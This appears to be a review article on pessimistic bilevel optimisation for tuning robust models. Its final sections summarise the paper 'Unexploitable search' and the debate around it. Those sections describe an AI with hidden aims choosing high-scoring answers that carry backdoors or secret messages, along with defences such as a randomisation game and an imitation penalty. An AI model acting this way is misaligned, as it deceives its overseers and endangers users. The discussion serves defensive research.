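During the warm-start run, the learned image and its label kept changing, and the classifier accumulated what it learned from each version, so the final image alone was almost useless. A developer who tunes settings for robustness this way therefore has to deploy the weights from that run, because retraining with the published settings may produce a much less robust model. The weights can also absorb information about the validation data, so the validation score may be too high.

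These tasks are extreme because a single image cannot hold much information about ten classes. Vicol and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Luketina and colleagues in which retraining from scratch worked better than keeping the warm-start model. That study tuned penalties on the weights and the amount of training noise, which may leave less room for memory.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to consider functions instead of weights. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with squared-error losses at both levels. Many weights may minimise the expected training loss, but the best function is unique. This does not settle robustness, because the function is unique only on inputs that the data distribution can produce, and an attacker may use others. It also leaves open the choice between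 the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which compute the same function. In synthetic experiments, El Khoury and colleagues found signs that the initial weights still influence which solution a bi-level method reaches.

### Tuning hyperparameters for the worst case

*Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the pessimistic formulation to linear classifiers. The developer limits the size of each weight, and training minimises the hinge loss within those limits. The upper level chooses the limits that minimise the validation loss of the worst classifier training could return. An extended version also covers classifiers whose training loss exceeds the minimum by up to a fraction ε of that minimum, so it adds no classifiers if the minimum is zero.

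Finding the worst classifier is hard because the validation loss has many local maxima. But if the loss is the number of mistakes, the classifier that makes the most mistakes on the true labels makes the fewest on reversed labels. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues therefore reversed some or all of the validation labels and minimised the loss on them. This method is exact when the loss is the number of mistakes, but only approximate for the hinge loss they used.

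Pessimistic tuning helped most when data were scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, five training examples and ten validation examples, optimistic tuning did barely better than guessing, while pessimistic tuning did much better. With more than about 50 examples in total, the two gave nearly the same results because training had only one solution. When an attacker altered the test examples, pessimistic tuning did consistently better if the validation examples were altered too. With clean validation examples, it helped only for some values of ε and, on a diabetes dataset, only against small alterations.

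The largest reported difference is hard to interpret. In a test that moved from handwritten digits to photographs of clothing, the pessimistic classifiers averaged about 97% accuracy and the optimistic ones about 86%. But for each optimistic setting, Apaydin Ustun and colleagues searched for a bad classifier among those that fit the training data, so ordinary training with optimistic settings might not score 86%. The result does show that pessimistic settings protect better against an unlucky outcome. A fairer comparison would train several classifiers under both settings in the usual way.

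### Protecting against near-optimal responses

Training usually stops slightly above the minimum, so a cautious developer should plan for those models too. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2024), in *Robust bilevel optimization for near-optimal lower-level solutions*, do this for general two-level problems. The lower level may return any member of the near-optimal set, which now changes with the developer's settings:

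Z(h; ε) = { θ : L(h, θ) ≤ min L(h, ·) + ε }

The main version of their problem requires the upper-level constraints to hold for every member of the set, while the objective still uses the optimistic response. A stricter version also evaluates the objective at the worst member of the set. For robust training, the constraint could require every model in Z(h; ε) to have an error rate under attack below a fixed limit.

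In an example from Besançon and colleagues, a leader wants to choose the smallest possible x ≥ 0. A follower responds with the largest number allowed, 1 + x/10, and the leader needs that response to be at least 1 − x/10. If the follower responds exactly, x = 0 works. If the follower can fall short by up to 0.1, the response to x = 0 could be 0.9, which is too low. The leader then has to raise x to 0.5, where the lowest possible response and the requirement are both 0.95. If x could not exceed 2, the leader could guard against shortfalls of up to 0.4. They use the term "radius of near-optimal feasibility" for the largest shortfall that still leaves the leader a solution.

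A tolerance can also give a problem an optimal solution when it would otherwise have none. In one application, an electricity supplier offers a discount to customers who book their consumption in advance. In a simplified version, a customer uses one unit of electricity, each unit booked costs the supplier the discount, and each unit not booked costs the supplier 1. A rational customer books everything for any positive discount, so the supplier can bring its cost arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking the discount. But with no discount the customer is indifferent and may book nothing, so the pessimistic cost jumps to 1 and there is no best discount. If the customer instead ignores savings of up to 0.01, the best discount is 0.1. The customer then leaves at most 0.1 units unbooked, and the supplier's cost is at most 0.19.

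The same reasoning applies to training. Adding a tiny penalty on large weights to the training loss may leave a single exact minimiser, but a run that stops 0.001 above the minimum could still end almost anywhere in the original set of minimisers. To steer training reliably, the designer's settings must put the loss of fragile models above the minimum by more than this tolerance.

Besançon and colleagues solve their problem by reformulating it as a single-level problem. This works only if the lower level is convex. Even when both levels are linear, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

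### Searching for the worst minimiser

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, replace the search for the worst minimiser with random sampling, which also works for some non-convex losses. For each setting h, their method has two parts:

1. It draws weights with a probability proportional to exp(−L(h, θ)/T). This is called a Gibbs distribution. As the temperature T approaches zero, nearly all the samples lie close to the minimisers.
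2. It averages U over the worst fraction q of the samples. This average is called a superquantile, and it approaches the maximum as q shrinks.

For example, if ten samples have U values from 1 to 10 and q is 0.2, the superquantile is 9.5. The method can calculate it without sorting the samples, as the lowest value over β of

β + (1/q) × average of max(0, U − β)

At β = 8, this is 8 + 5 × 0.3, which is 9.5.

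The method then compares nearby settings to see which way to adjust h. Its cost depends mainly on k, the dimension of the set of minimisers. Within a distance r of the worst minimiser lies only a share of the set proportional to rᵏ, so random samples seldom come close to it when k is large. Masiha and colleagues prove that the error in the worst value is of the order of

q^(1/k) + √T/q

We can reduce this to about 0.1 by setting q = 0.1ᵏ. The worst tenth of the samples is then enough when k = 1, but k = 10 requires the worst ten-billionth.

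The latest version of the paper bounds the number of gradients of the training loss that the whole method needs. With m settings, the bound is of the order of

m^(8k+11) τ^(−2) (τr)^(−8k−10)

Here τ measures how close the result must be to a stationary point, and r is now the size of the neighbourhood of settings used to judge this. With one setting, k = 1 and τ = r = 0.1, this comes to 10³⁸ gradients, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of weights. Each further dimension multiplies that number by 10¹⁶. The method may need far fewer gradients in practice, but no method can avoid exponential growth altogether. Masiha and colleagues show that finding the highest U to within τ takes on the order of (1/τ)ᵏ evaluations in the worst case, which makes a network with a million weights and half a million spare dimensions far too large. The same limit applies to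 finding the most robust minimiser.

The theory also assumes that the minimisers form a single connected, bounded surface and that the loss rises fast enough near it. The two-weight model violates the first assumption because its minimisers form two separate, unbounded curves. The experiments that compare the method with earlier ones use its optimistic variant, so they don't test how well it protects against the worst minimiser.

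A developer worried about an unlucky training run can use a superquantile with less computation by applying it to real training runs, for instance by training 50 models under each setting and averaging the robustness of the five least robust. This covers only models that the training algorithm tends to produce, whereas the pessimistic formulation also covers minimisers that the algorithm would never reach.

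### When the solver has aims of its own

When a solver deliberately looks for harmful solutions, the designer can't model a harmful result as bad luck. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers AI systems that do open-ended work such as writing code or giving research advice, where many different answers to the same request can deserve a high score. A system with hidden aims could pick the ones that make later attacks easier or contain secret messages, without losing any reward.

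They formalise this as follows. Let x be a request, y an answer and R(x, y) a reward between 0 and 1. Let A* be an agent whose average reward is close to the best achievable. The agent A that the developer actually has must do nearly as well:

average of R(x, A(x)) ≥ average of R(x, A*(x)) − ε

The agent meets this limit in whichever way gives the highest average of a hidden reward H(x, y). This is the relaxed bi-level problem, except that the agent supplies the upper-level criterion while the developer sets the training objective. Pfau and Irving call it the exploitable search problem. They also consider an agent that uses its choice of answer to send information. If each request has 1,024 equally good answers, each choice can carry ten bits.

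They restrict the problem to low-stakes settings, in which no single bad answer is catastrophic and the danger comes from many answers that serve the same hidden aim. They would make the agent choose at random among the good answers. If 1% of the high-scoring programs for a task contain a security flaw, an agent with hidden aims could deliver a flawed program every time, while an agent choosing at random would do so only 1% of the time.

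Rewarding variety alone doesn't achieve this. An agent could produce over a million versions of the same flawed program by picking each of 20 variable names at random from two options. Another idea from computer science is to accept only answers whose random k-bit hash is zero. But a random answer passes with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, and Pfau and Irving expect k might have to be in the thousands.

### The randomisation game

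Pfau and Irving instead propose a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob sees the request and chooses a classifier that labels some answers "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and is not labelled evil.

The "evil" label is meant to punish Alice for being predictable and need not have anything to do with harm. Suppose a request has four correct answers, two of which contain a backdoor. If Alice always gives the same backdoored answer, Bob can label every answer evil except one of the other three, and he wins every time. If she picks each answer a quarter of the time, Bob's best option is to leave one answer unlabelled, so Alice wins a quarter of the games.

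With unlimited computing power and a reward of either 0 or 1, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose uniformly among the correct answers and for Bob to leave one of them unlabelled at random. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's hidden aim, because he gains an advantage whenever she departs from a uniform choice.

A uniform choice is safe only if enough of the correct answers are good. Pfau and Irving's symmetric-solutions assumption is therefore that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar reward. This would hold if each bad answer were a good one with a subtle flaw that somebody could remove. Their conclusion that at least half of Alice's answers will be good follows only if different bad answers have different good ones nearby. If there is one clean program and nine versions of it with different backdoors, every bad answer has a good one nearby, yet a uniform choice is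 bad 90% of the time.

Even a 50% limit on bad answers helps against some plans but not others. If each answer is independently bad half the time, a plan that needs ten bad answers in a row succeeds about 0.1% of the time, while a plan that needs only one bad answer in ten succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

The ideal equilibrium is no easier to compute than the most varied strategy. The game may have an advantage, though, because Bob can be limited to classifiers that a short prompt can describe. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from that kind of variety. This works only if every important kind of harm has a short description and Alice and Bob do not share hidden aims and collude.

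### Would the game reward bad answers?

In the discussion below the post, a critic argues that the game could make a harmless model worse. Suppose Bob has only two classifiers, one that labels backdoored answers evil and one that labels clean answers evil. If Alice always writes clean code, Bob uses the second classifier, supplies a backdoored program and wins. Alice's best strategy is to include a backdoor half the time, even if she would never have done so without the game. Removing the second classifier would make the game pointless, because Alice could win by being good and the developer could reward good answers directly. The critic sees no way to reduce the share of bad answers from half to almost none.

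One of the authors replied that the emphasis on symmetric solutions hides how rare bad answers should be. If nearly all high-scoring answers are harmless, choosing uniformly among them will nearly always give a harmless one. Only a few of Bob's classifiers would concern safety, and against a harmless Alice he would mostly use others, such as one that checks whether a research proposal draws on a particular paper. The critic objected that this argument relies on the ideal, fully random equilibrium that restricting the classifiers was meant to avoid.

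The risk of a bad answer depends heavily on Bob's options. If ten of 1,000 correct answers are bad, a uniform choice is bad 1% of the time. If Bob can only distinguish good answers from bad, the game raises that figure to 50%. The author then separated three possible goals. Two seemed feasible, namely making Alice cover a wide range of answers and preventing her from serving the same hidden aim across many requests. The third, keeping the total probability of harm low, would need many classifiers that only good answers can satisfy, and the author doubted that these exist for backdoors in code. In the reply, the author therefore defended the game for low-stakes settings and largely conceded the objection for high-stakes ones.

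The critic also thinks the problem is narrower than it looks. One of Pfau and Irving's examples is an AI adviser that gives sound advice but never mentions mistakes in the researchers' experiments. If people can recognise such a mistake once somebody points it out, an answer that mentions it would win a direct comparison, so leaving it out would lower the adviser's reward. That would leave only flaws that nobody can explain convincingly to a human, and plans spread over so many steps that no reviewer sees the whole plan.

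### Staying close to human imitation

The critic would rather train the AI to prefer ordinary answers. At random points in the AI's work, a human takes over and continues as well and as safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the AI for departing from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the AI often does something that the imitator would rarely do. If the AI always takes a step that a human would take half the time, the penalty for that step is ln 2, or about 0.7. The penalty rises to about 6.9 if a human would take the step once in a thousand times.

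This lets the developer control the upper-level criterion again. The penalised reward is a weighted sum, but a developer could also choose the agent that diverges least from human behaviour among those whose reward is within ε of the best. The result depends on how well human-likeness tracks safety. The penalty would be small for a backdoor that resembles a common human mistake and large for an excellent but unusual solution.

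The author worried mainly that human continuations would limit a system meant to surpass human researchers, and that collecting them throughout training may be impractical. Staying close to an ordinary pretrained model would be easier, but the critic points out that such a model might have hidden aims or be much less capable than a human. The two proposals are compatible, and the author wanted to see them compared.

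One proposed test would be fairly convincing. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. The method would pass if the rate of vulnerabilities returned to its original level after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of vulnerable examples. The same test could measure how quickly the imitation penalty removes this behavior and how many human continuations it requires.
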